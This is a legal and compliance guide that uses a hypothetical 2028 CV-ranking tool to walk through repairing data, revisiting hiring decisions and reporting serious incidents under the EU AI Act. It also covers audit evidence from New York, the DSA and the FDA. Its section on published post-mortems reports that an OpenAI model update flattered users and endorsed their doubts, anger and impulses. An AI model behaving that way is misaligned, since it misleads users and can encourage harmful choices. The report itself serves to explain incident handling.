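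If there is no time for a full copy, engineers should save what they can and record every change they make, when they made it and why.

### Repairing the data

In **tracing** the fault, an engineer finds the first application with the renamed field and confirms that the fault began on 1 March. The engineer also looks for every place the faulty records went. They produced rankings, but employers may also have exported the scores to their personnel systems, and the company would have used the records to retrain the model at the end of the month.

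**Quarantine** keeps the 4,800 records out of ranking, training and the reference figures for monitoring. Staff mark the records and block their use but do not delete them, because they are evidence and identify the people to help.

**Correction** means importing the original applications again under the new field name. The company should not fill in missing answers with a guess such as "no career break". About 2% of applicants normally leave the question blank, so of 16,000 applications, about 320 should still have no answer after the repair, and about 4,480 should regain one. If 1,500 are still blank, the import is not yet working. If the company kept no original file, it can ask the job board to send the application again or ask the applicant.

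**Re-scoring** should use the model version that was live in March, so that any change in score comes from restoring the answer and not from a model update. The company also has to rebuild the whole list for each vacancy, including applicants from other job boards, because when one applicant moves up, another moves down.

**Retraining** is necessary only if the model was trained on the bad data. Here the company caught the fault before the month's retraining, so quarantining the data is enough. If it had found the fault in May, it would have had to restore the version trained before March or train a new one without the faulty records.

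These records are still unsafe to train on after the career-break field is corrected, because of the feedback loop. Recruiters never opened many of these CVs, so the fault caused their "not invited to interview" labels. The company could wait for recruiters to reassess the applications, or permanently exclude all 4,800 and lose 12% of one month's data. Excluding them is simpler, provided the remaining data still include enough people with career breaks.

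### Revisiting decisions

About 450 of the 4,480 people, one in ten, had taken a career break and lost an explanation that could have helped them. If the company asked employers to look only at those who move up after re-scoring, it would be relying on the tool to identify the people harmed by the tool's own mistake, and the tool wrongly rejects some qualified people even when it works properly.

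The 4,800 applications would take 240 hours to read, but an average employer has only 40 of them, which would take two hours. An employer that receives 5,000 applications a month has about 600 of them, which would take 30 hours. Such an employer could start with the roughly 56 people who reported a career break and anyone else whom the corrected ranking moves into the part of the list that recruiters normally open. Recruiters should read these applications without seeing the old or new rank.

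The employer's options depend on how far the hiring has gone. If the vacancy is still open, the employer continues with the corrected list. If interviews have begun, it invites more people but does not cancel any existing invitations, since the candidates already invited did nothing wrong. If somebody has accepted the job, the employer can usually only offer to consider the affected applicant for a similar one, and its lawyer should assess whether that applicant has a discrimination claim.

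### What to tell rejected applicants

Article 26(11) requires employers to tell applicants about the tool, but not to report an error afterwards. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly and adversely affects them, but they must ask for it, and applicants who don't know about the fault have little reason to. The GDPR requires organisations to take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate personal data without delay. It also lets people contest certain fully automated decisions, which may include rejecting an applicant whose CV no recruiter opened.

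Employers should write to every rejected applicant whose answer the tool lost, including those whose rank hardly changed, even if thousands of letters worry people who would have been rejected anyway. The only evidence that they would have been rejected comes from the employer and the provider, and time limits for legal claims may already be running. Under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, an applicant normally has two months from the rejection to claim compensation for discrimination. If an employer waits until June to explain a rejection from March, the applicant may no longer be able to claim.

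The first letter can go out as soon as the employer knows who was affected. After the review, a second one gives the result:

> Because of a software fault, the tool we use to rank applications did not read your answer about a career break. On [date] a recruiter read your full application without seeing the ranking. [We would like to invite you to an interview. / We have not changed our decision, because … / We have already filled this post but would like to consider you for …] You can write to [name] by [date] to ask how the tool affected our decision or to ask for a different person to review it.

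The reason in the second option has to concern the applicant's own qualifications, because "Other candidates were stronger" does not show whether anybody read the CV. The letter should not say that the fault made no difference unless the recruiter's reading supports that.

### When a repair needs a new conformity assessment

Under Article 43(4), as the European Commission reproduces it, a repair that substantially modifies a system requires a new conformity assessment, even if only current customers will use the modified system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

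Every repair under Article 20 is meant to restore compliance, so in one sense every repair affects it. The definition of substantial modification covers any unplanned change that affects compliance. Read literally, it could require a new assessment for the correction of a field name. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, avoids this result by drawing on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. The guide treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. In CERRE's summary of the guide's test, a change is substantial when it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and so calls for new protective measures. A repair that returns the tool to its assessed state does none of these things.

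On that test, the likely answers for the CV-ranking tool are:

| Repair | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the renamed field | No | The tool does again what the company assessed |
| Restore last month's version | Normally no | An earlier assessment already covers that version |
| Retrain without the faulty records, within the limits set in the first assessment | No | The company planned for it |
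| Remove career breaks from the model altogether | Possibly | Rankings may shift between men and women in ways nobody has assessed |
| Replace the model with another company's language model | Probably, unless the first assessment covered it | Accuracy, bias and robustness all need fresh evidence |
| Add analysis of applicants' videos | Yes, if the first assessment did not cover it | A new function with new risks |

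Article 43(4) also exempts planned changes to systems that "continue to learn" after sale. Recital 128 describes these as systems that adapt automatically, which may not include a model that engineers retrain every month. The company does not need the exemption, though, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes.

CERRE works through the example of a retailer with a CV-screening system and leaves several cases open, including routine retraining that slightly shifts results between demographic groups. It also notes that a provider can choose how broad to make its first assessment. However, the provider must actually have assessed the changes it lists, so a general statement that the model may change is not enough. CERRE's members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which gave support or input to the project and would benefit from generous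 rules on updates, but its interpretation follows established product law. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question when the paper appeared in June 2026.

An employer that learns of the career-break fault might respond by adding points for everyone with a gap in their CV. This resembles a case CERRE leaves open, in which a personnel department changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page. If the provider had not foreseen the employer's adjustment and it affects compliance, the employer could become the provider of a modified system, with all of a provider's duties. The employer should therefore suspend the ranking and leave the repair to the original provider.

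If a repair needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide does not require the company to repeat tests on parts the change does not affect. The tool stays off until the assessment is finished. It is usually quicker to make the smallest repair that restores the assessed state and leave any redesign for a later release.

Even a planned repair can disrupt systems that depend on the tool. In another of CERRE's examples, a routine update makes a hospital's surgical risk model more accurate, but a ward alarm tuned to the old scores may then perform worse. Employers that feed the tool's scores into their own software need to know when the scores change.

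The incident lead can close the incident once new applications have passed through the repaired import correctly for about a week, every employer has dealt with its share of the 4,800, the letters have gone out, and the check that would have caught the fault on 1 March is running. If an employer has not answered, the incident stays open because that employer's applicants are still waiting.

### Three published post-mortems

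Companies seldom publish detailed accounts of their own failures, but Equifax, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one that includes dates.

Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, sent lenders wrong credit scores between 17 March and 6 April 2022. In a statement on 2 August that year, it said a coding error on an older server had miscalculated some of the values used to compute the scores. The credit reports were correct. Equifax said most scores did not change and fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more. It expected only a small number to have received a different credit decision. The case resembles the renamed field, since the scoring formula worked as designed on bad inputs.

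On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Late on 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

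Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. From 5 August, the first fault sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change in how traffic was distributed on 29 August greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third arose when a code change exposed a hidden error in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The error interfered with how the model chose its next word.

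| | Equifax, 2022 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company noticed | Its statement gives no explanation | User feedback and internal signals over a weekend | User complaints, which its own tests did not confirm at first |
| How long it ran | About three weeks | About four days | About a month for the routing fault, one to three weeks for the others |
| How the company contained it | Corrected the code | New instructions, then a rollback | Corrected the routing and rolled back the other changes |
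| What it changed afterwards | Sped up the server's move to a cloud system with more monitoring | Tests for flattery, and power for concerns about behaviour to block a release | More sensitive tests, run continuously on the live service |

OpenAI and Anthropic both had extensive automated tests, but users' reactions did much to expose the problem in each case. A provider that treats complaints as a customer-service matter would lose that evidence. Anthropic's diagnosis took longer partly because three faults produced different symptoms on different systems, and partly because its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Those rules protect users, so the remedy is to agree in advance on a procedure for opening the records an investigation needs.

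Anthropic's figures also show why a company should count the people affected as well as the requests. The routing fault affected a small share of requests for most of the time it lasted, but about 30% of the people who used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Similarly, an applicant who applies to five employers through the CV-ranking tool has five chances of being ranked wrongly.

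OpenAI and Anthropic could end most of the harm by restoring good answers, since a user can ask again. The lenders that relied on Equifax had already made loan decisions by the time it corrected the code on 6 April. Equifax published its statement 118 days after the correction, and until then someone refused a loan in March had little way of knowing that it might be worth applying again.

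## Deciding what to report, to whom and by when

On Tuesday 14 March 2028, the day after an employer complained about the CV-ranking tool, an engineer finishes re-ranking the affected applications with the missing answers restored. About 450 of these applicants had taken a career break, and 90 of them move back into the part of the list that recruiters normally open. The company's lawyer must now decide whether Article 73 requires the company to report the fault. The article binds the company because the rules for Annex III systems have applied since December 2027. The lawyer should decide the same day, because companies must report some incidents within two days.

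### The four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction counts as serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, gives examples of each:

| Harm | Examples from the draft guidance |
|---|---|
| (a) Death, or serious harm to a person's health | A life-threatening injury, a stay in hospital, a serious psychological illness |
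| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Loss of a power substation that takes years to replace, or of patient records that nobody can restore |
| (c) Breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights | A recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Damage that leaves property unusable for its purpose, contamination of natural resources |

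The guidance is not binding, and the final version is late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission listed the guidance as still under preparation in its Omnibus proposal, and no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Other support for the high-risk rules is also unfinished. The Commission is taking comments until January 2027 on a template for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

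The draft defines malfunction broadly, including misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and any failure to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. The renamed field easily qualifies. But a malfunction becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four harms, so the company would not have to report a faulty release that an engineer caught before any recruiter saw the rankings.

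### Directly or indirectly

Under the draft guidance, a fault causes a harm if the harm would not have happened in that form without the fault, even if a person's decision comes between the two. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the misreading, and the wrong treatment injures the patient. In another, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain. The company cannot argue that recruiters made the final decisions, because they never opened many of the CVs.

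The draft excludes harm from users' unexpected errors but covers harm from the system's intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Recruiters who open only the first 30 CVs are behaving predictably, so the draft would cover any resulting harm. If an employer used the tool to choose staff for redundancy, against clear instructions, the resulting harm might fall outside the duty to report, but the provider would have to show that it could not have foreseen this use.

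Article 73(2) requires the provider to report once it has established a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", so it doesn't need proof. The draft's wording on causation could mean either "reasonably likely" or "more likely than not". The company should use the lower standard because that is the one in the Act. The results of re-ranking the applications meet that standard for the 90 people who moved up. The other 360 would probably have stayed too low for recruiters to open their CVs, even with their answers intact.

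### Does the renamed field breach fundamental rights?

The fault did not kill anyone, damage infrastructure or destroy property, so the decision depends on the third kind of harm. The EU's equal-treatment directive, 2006/54/EC, prohibits indirect sex discrimination in recruitment, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. It doesn't have to be intentional.

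Suppose that women make up half of the 4,480 people whose answers the tool lost and 63 of the 90 who lost their place. The fault then caused 2.8% of the women and 1.2% of the men to lose their place. Women were more than twice as likely as men to lose their place, and a software fault serves no legitimate aim that could justify the difference.

Article 3(49) requires harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment to be "serious", but does not use that word for breaches of fundamental rights. Read literally, it covers any breach of the laws protecting those rights, however few people are affected. The European Commission rejects that reading in its draft, which would require reports only of breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", meaning rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission argues that Article 73 concerns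 serious incidents and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports requiring no action.

Some threshold makes sense. Data protection is a fundamental right and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so if the Act is read literally, a single wrong date of birth could be a serious incident. But the Act has no "large scale" test, and the Court of Justice does not have to follow the Commission's guidance. The draft guidance also quotes definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that weaken the case for its own reading. The OECD's definition of an "AI incident" covers violations of human rights, while its definition of a "serious AI incident" requires a serious violation. The Act's wording is closer to the first definition, so the legislators may have left out "serious" on purpose.

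The company still has some arguments against reporting. Its tool did not use applicants' sex, it lost men's answers too, and 90 people is a small number compared with the 16,000 applications ranked during the fault. Employers can still invite applicants for vacancies that remain open, which may prevent some of the harm. The draft gives no figure for "large scale", so nobody can be certain that this fault reaches it.

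The case for reporting is stronger. The draft uses recruitment as an example both of indirect causation and of a reportable breach of rights. The fault also removed the explanations of all applicants from that job board who had taken a career break, at every employer that received its applications. Scale is better judged by whether a fault systematically affects a whole group than by the number of victims found in the first two days. Missing a required report could lead to a penalty and would make the company's later explanations harder to believe, while an unnecessary report would take some staff time and prompt questions from an authority.

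The same reasoning gives different answers for other events:

| Event at the CV-ranking company | Report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is down for six hours | No | A malfunction, but it causes none of the four harms |
| The tool misreads one woman's parental leave, and the employer rejects her | Unclear | The Act's wording may cover it, but the draft's "large scale" test does not |
| The parser fault from the 2029 audit mislabels parental leave in about 2,400 applications | Probably | It systematically disadvantages people who took leave, more of them women |
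| A rejected applicant develops severe depression | Only if a link to a fault in the tool is reasonably likely | The draft counts serious psychological illness as harm to health |

If the lawyer decides not to report, the file should contain the facts known that day, the reasons for the decision and a date to review it, because a fault that seems to affect five people may turn out a few days later to affect 500.

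### How long the provider has

The provider must report immediately after it establishes the causal link or its reasonable likelihood. The Act also sets a latest date for each type of incident, as reprinted by artificialintelligenceact.eu:

- **15 days** after awareness of the incident, in most cases.
- **10 days** if someone has died. The duty to report immediately then begins as soon as the provider suspects a causal link.
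- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement".

The term "widespread infringement" matters to the CV-ranking company because its customers are in three Member States. Article 3(61) describes two kinds. In one, a breach of EU law protecting individuals harms the collective interests of people living in at least two Member States other than the one where the breach originated or the provider is based. In the other, the same operator commits breaches with common features in at least three Member States at once. The Act does not join the two descriptions with "and" or "or", but a similar definition in EU consumer law uses "or".

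Under the draft guidance, the two-day limit applies to a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. The draft describes a collective interest as one shared by a group, not held by a single person, and gives environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions as examples. Equal treatment of women in recruitment fits that description, though the draft doesn't list it. The company probably has 15 days to report if the job board operates in only one country, but the two-day limit may well apply if the board sends applications from all three. An engineer should therefore sort the affected applications by country within hours of discovering the fault.

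Under Regulation 1182/71, the EU's general law on time limits, the day of the event does not count. A limit that would end on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day, and any period of two days or more must include at least two working days. If the provider learns of the fault on Monday 13 March, a two-day limit ends on Wednesday 15 March.

### The first report

Article 73(5) allows a provider to send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. It sets no deadline for the complete report, so the provider should propose one. The European Commission published a draft reporting template with the draft guidance so that providers could prepare. Whatever the final form looks like, the authority will need to know which system failed, what harm may have followed, when the company found out and what it has done since. The CV-ranking company could write:

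> This is a first, incomplete report. From 1 to 12 March 2028, our CV-ranking tool [version] did not read answers about career breaks in applications from one job board. This affected about 4,480 applications to [number] employers in [Member States]. Tests indicate that 90 people lost their place near the top of a list, 63 of them women, which may amount to indirect sex discrimination. An employer noticed a problem on 9 March and told us on 13 March. We stopped ranking applications from this source that morning and have kept a copy of the system. We do not yet know how many people missed an interview. We will report again by 31 March. You can reach our incident lead at [telephone number].

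The report gives both dates of awareness because the authority may disagree with the company about which one counts. It separates what the company has measured from what the company suspects. If the company plans to alter the system during its investigation, the report can also include the notice that Article 73(6) requires.

The CV-ranking company could state in its report that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though this would not stop an authority from using the facts. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the same is true of reporting on the Commission's separate template for incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models.

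### Who receives it

A provider reports to the market surveillance authority of each Member State where the incident occurred. For an online tool, that could be where the server, the employer or the applicant is located. The draft guidance uses the deployer's place of business if the provider does not know the exact location. The CV-ranking company should do the same and, if the fault affected employers in all three countries, send three reports, because Article 73 does not provide for a lead authority that would accept a single report.

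The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must immediately inform the Commission of any serious incident. If the incident is a breach of fundamental rights, it must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights, which for the renamed field would include the national equality body. The draft expects providers to answer authorities within 24 hours, so the contact named in the report needs a deputy.

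Article 75(1a), added by the Omnibus, requires providers of systems under the AI Office's supervision to report to the Office instead, within the same time limits. This would apply to a recruitment tool built on the provider's own general-purpose model. The Office must pass the information to the authority in the provider's home country, but the article does not expressly require it to inform the authority where the harm occurred. If a provider based in Ireland reports harm to applicants in Portugal, the Portuguese authority may therefore first hear of it from an employer.

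### What the employer must do

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor, if there is one, and the market surveillance authority. The deployer must notify the authority even if the provider promises to send its own report. Law enforcement authorities do not have to disclose sensitive operational data.

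In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer with the necessary adjustments, and under the draft a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. An employer that identified a serious incident on Thursday 9 March would therefore have to inform the provider by Friday. If nobody replied by Saturday, the employer would have to send the full report itself. Although it cannot investigate a model it does not control, it can describe the rankings, the vacancies and its attempts to reach the provider.

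In the example, the employer waits until Monday 13 March. Whether this broke the rule depends on whether the employer had seen one odd ranking on Thursday or a pattern of them. Employers should report a suspicion before they are certain, because the provider can check it much faster than a personnel department can.

An employer that fails to report an incident can face a heavier fine than a provider that fails to report one. For systems under national supervision, the ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover applies to breaches of deployers' duties under Article 26, including the duty to report, but not to a provider's missed report under Article 73 alone.

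### 24 March or 28 March?

Under Article 73(2), the 15 days run from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware". The employer notices the problem on 9 March and tells the provider on 13 March. The deadline is therefore Friday 24 March if the period starts with the employer's awareness, or Tuesday 28 March if it starts with the provider's.

The earlier date has some support, because the article mentions the deployer and is meant to warn authorities early. If only the provider's awareness counted, an employer that was slow to tell the provider could delay the warning while more applicants were ranked wrongly.

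But "where applicable" more naturally refers to a deployer that has to report in the provider's place. Article 73(5) uses the same phrase to describe who may submit an incomplete report, and a deployer submits one only when it cannot reach the provider. The draft guidance's main passage on deadlines counts all three limits from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, though a passage on infrastructure refers to the awareness of the "provider/deployer".

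Counting from the earlier date could also impose a duty that a careful provider could not meet, which the legislators are unlikely to have intended. If an employer kept quiet for 16 days, the provider would miss the deadline before it knew of the fault. Under the two-day limit, the deadline would be the end of 13 March, the day the CV-ranking company first hears of the problem.

On the better reading, the deadline is therefore 28 March, though no court has confirmed this. The company must still report immediately after 14 March, when the engineer's test made a causal link reasonably likely, rather than wait until either date. A report on 24 March would meet the 15-day limit on both readings, but the company would still have to explain the ten-day delay.

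It can also be unclear when a company becomes aware of an incident, because the draft guidance doesn't define awareness. The draft borrows its examples of serious harm to health from EU guidance on medical devices, which treats a company as aware from the day the first employee receives information about a possible serious incident. The CV-ranking company should do the same and record the day the complaint reaches customer support, not the day support passes it to the lawyer.

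### Medical devices and other sectors

Some providers already report incidents under other EU laws, so Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Article 73(10) applies this limit to AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them. If an AI system for detecting skin cancer misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under the medical device rules. If the system regularly misses tumours on darker skin, the manufacturer may also have to report that under the AI Act. Each Member State chooses the authority that receives these reports.

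Article 73(9) sets a similar limit for Annex III systems whose providers are "subject to" equivalent reporting duties. The draft guidance names three laws that impose such duties: NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors; the directive on the resilience of critical entities; and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for financial firms. Two of the guidance's examples would remain reportable under the AI Act. In one, an AI system that manages power shortages uses a proxy for household income and repeatedly cuts off poor areas. In the other, a lender's model uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods.

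The draft applies the exception too broadly when it concludes that providers of AI systems in energy, water and transport need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Act's exception depends on the provider's own duties under other laws. A software company that sells a control system to a power station may not be subject to NIS2 or the critical entities directive, even though its customer is. If such companies were exempt, the two-day limit for infrastructure would apply to almost nobody. An earlier passage of the draft supports this narrower reading, because under it a provider that learns of a customer's NIS2 report should treat the event as a serious incident under the AI Act if its AI system caused irreversible disruption. A supplier should therefore check whether the other law binds the supplier itself before relying on the exception.

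Makers of lifts, toys and most other products in Section A of Annex I have no such exception and may have to report the same event twice. The draft includes machinery in this group, but the Omnibus has since moved it to Section B, where Article 73 does not apply directly.

### Other laws and their clocks

One event can trigger duties under several laws, each with its own definition of an incident. The table compares these laws with the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules are the newest and have applied since 11 September 2026. *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (The Brussels Times, 2026) sets out their deadlines.

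| Law | Trigger | Who informs whom | Time limits | The renamed field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider informs the market surveillance authority or the AI Office | Immediately; at most 15, 10 or 2 days | Probably |
| GDPR | A security breach affecting personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Employer informs the data protection authority; provider informs the employer | 72 hours for the employer; without undue delay for the provider | Probably not, as security did not fail |
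| NIS2 | A significant incident at an organisation the directive covers | Organisation informs the national cyber response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month of the notification | Probably not, as the service kept running |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturer reports through an EU platform | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or one month for an incident | No |
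| DORA | A major IT incident at a financial firm | Firm informs its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after awareness; update 72 hours after the first notice; final report within a month of the update | No |
| Medical device rules | A serious incident involving a device | Manufacturer informs the device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | No |

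The answers would change if an attacker broke into the CV-ranking tool, copied applicants' CVs and altered the scores. Suppose the company finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday and tells all 120 employers at noon. If NIS2 covers the company, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Each employer has until noon on Thursday to notify its data protection authority, unless the theft is unlikely to put applicants at risk. If the altered scores led to discrimination, the company must also report under the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act probably wouldn't apply to a tool that runs only as an online service, but it could if the company also supplied an app.

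Conflicting accounts of an incident can cause more trouble than the deadlines. Chatzitheodorou warns in *Four clocks, one incident* that the first filing may become the official record against which regulators judge every later one. The paper is about health software, for which the Cyber Resilience Act adds a fourth set of deadlines to those of NIS2, the GDPR and the medical device rules. The AI Act can add a fifth. The CV-ranking company should keep one dated fact sheet that separates confirmed facts from estimates, and use it to fill in every form. If a figure changes, the company should send the correction to every authority that received the old one.

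Companies cannot yet file all these reports in one place. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs a single platform for reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, as described in Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026). In November 2025 the Commission proposed a wider single entry point, in a bill separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act. The entry point would accept reports under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and some other laws, but not under Article 73 of the AI Act. The bill would also extend the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches from 72 hours to 96.

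The Council, which represents the Member States' governments, agreed its position on the bill on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position includes a new approach to reporting cybersecurity and data incidents (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The Council still has to negotiate the final text with Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until a law passes, an incident response plan needs a separate contact and form for each authority.

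### Objections to the draft guidance

The most common complaint is that companies cannot tell what they have to report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of the terms in Article 3(49), many of which the Act leaves vague or undefined. The draft clarifies some of them. For example, it explains when disruption is irreversible and suggests that damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price. But its test for fundamental rights creates a new uncertainty, because companies must report breaches "on a large scale" without knowing whether 90 people are enough.

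The opposite objection to the "large scale" test is that it weakens the law. A small employer's tool might exclude all 12 women who apply in a year. Their rights matter as much as those of applicants to a large company, and an early report could reveal the same fault elsewhere. The final guidance could address both objections by requiring a report whenever a fault systematically disadvantages a protected group, however few people it affects, and leaving isolated errors to the complaints process.

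Duplicate reporting is another concern, and the Commission asked for comments and examples on how the Act interacts with other reporting laws. In the draft, the Commission promises to explain some of these overlaps "at a later point". The draft also has unfinished passages, including a blank where an example for medical devices should be.

The Commission does not appear to have published a reply to the comments. The legislators could have settled some of these questions through the Omnibus, but they left Article 73 and the definition of a serious incident unchanged. The company should therefore record which version of the guidance it relied on for each decision and, when the final version appears, review any decision not to report.

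## How audits and incident reports have worked in practice

The Act's rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027, so nobody can measure their effects yet. The closest evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring tools, the EU's audits of large online platforms and American reports on medical devices. This evidence is fairly good on whether companies complied, but much weaker on whether fewer people were harmed.

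### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, covers products much like the CV-ranking tool. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the same share for the group it selects most often. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a discrimination claim.

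For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). These figures are not compliance rates, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer without a report may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have concluded that its recruiters make the real decisions. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

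Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It received two in about two years, according to *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. Complaints could also fail to reach the department: when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of their test calls never got through to it. The department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Potential cases are not proven violations, and 32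 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate, but the gap suggests that the department's checks missed many problems.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, a study of New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. It did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers decided this among themselves.

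Even with full compliance, audits would miss some faults. Suppose the CV-ranking tool normally puts equal shares of men and women in the part of the list that recruiters open. During the twelve days in March 2028 affected by the renamed field, 63 women and 27 men dropped out of that part. If half of the 90 people who replaced them were women, the impact ratio for women would still be about 0.95, and an audit on the New York model would have found nothing wrong.

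### Audits of large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its rules on access and independence are much more detailed than New York's. Platforms must let auditors see relevant data and enter their premises. An audit firm may not have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and it may audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row.

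The auditors rate compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments or negative, and one negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. If the overall opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditors' recommendations or why it won't. It must then publish the audit and its response, without confidential details. The AI Act has no similar requirement for the CV-ranking tool, whose provider can keep an internal audit private unless an authority asks for it.

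Platforms published the first of these audits in late November 2024. They had chosen and paid the auditors, mostly large accounting firms. A bigger weakness is that no official benchmark defines how far platforms must reduce the "systemic risks" they have to assess, such as harm to children or to elections. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Auditors may reject them, but two firms can still judge similar platforms by different standards, which makes their ratings hard to compare.

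The main enforcement case so far did not depend on these published audits. In July 2024, four months before the first ones appeared, the Commission announced preliminary findings that the social network X misled users with its paid blue checkmarks and broke the rules on its advertising archive and on researchers' access to data. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. The audits may still have led platforms to fix problems quietly. No published study appears to compare harm on the platforms before and after the audits, so their effect on users is unknown.

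### Reports on AI medical devices

In the United States, medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. The FDA publishes these reports in a database. The reporting duty is much older than the AI Act and covers hundreds of AI products, so the database is the best available evidence of what regulators receive when they require incident reports.

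Very few AI medical devices generate any incident reports. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, leaving fewer than 20 for the other 800 or more. Those devices may be safe, or their failures may go unrecognised. A doctor who accepts a wrong reading of a scan often has no way to know the software was at fault. The paper also criticises the reporting database as poorly suited to problems such as drift, where a model slowly becomes less accurate, because the database was designed for devices that break.

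The reports that do arrive often contain too little information to help anyone find the fault, even when they satisfy a legal duty. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that contain AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI and that another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell.

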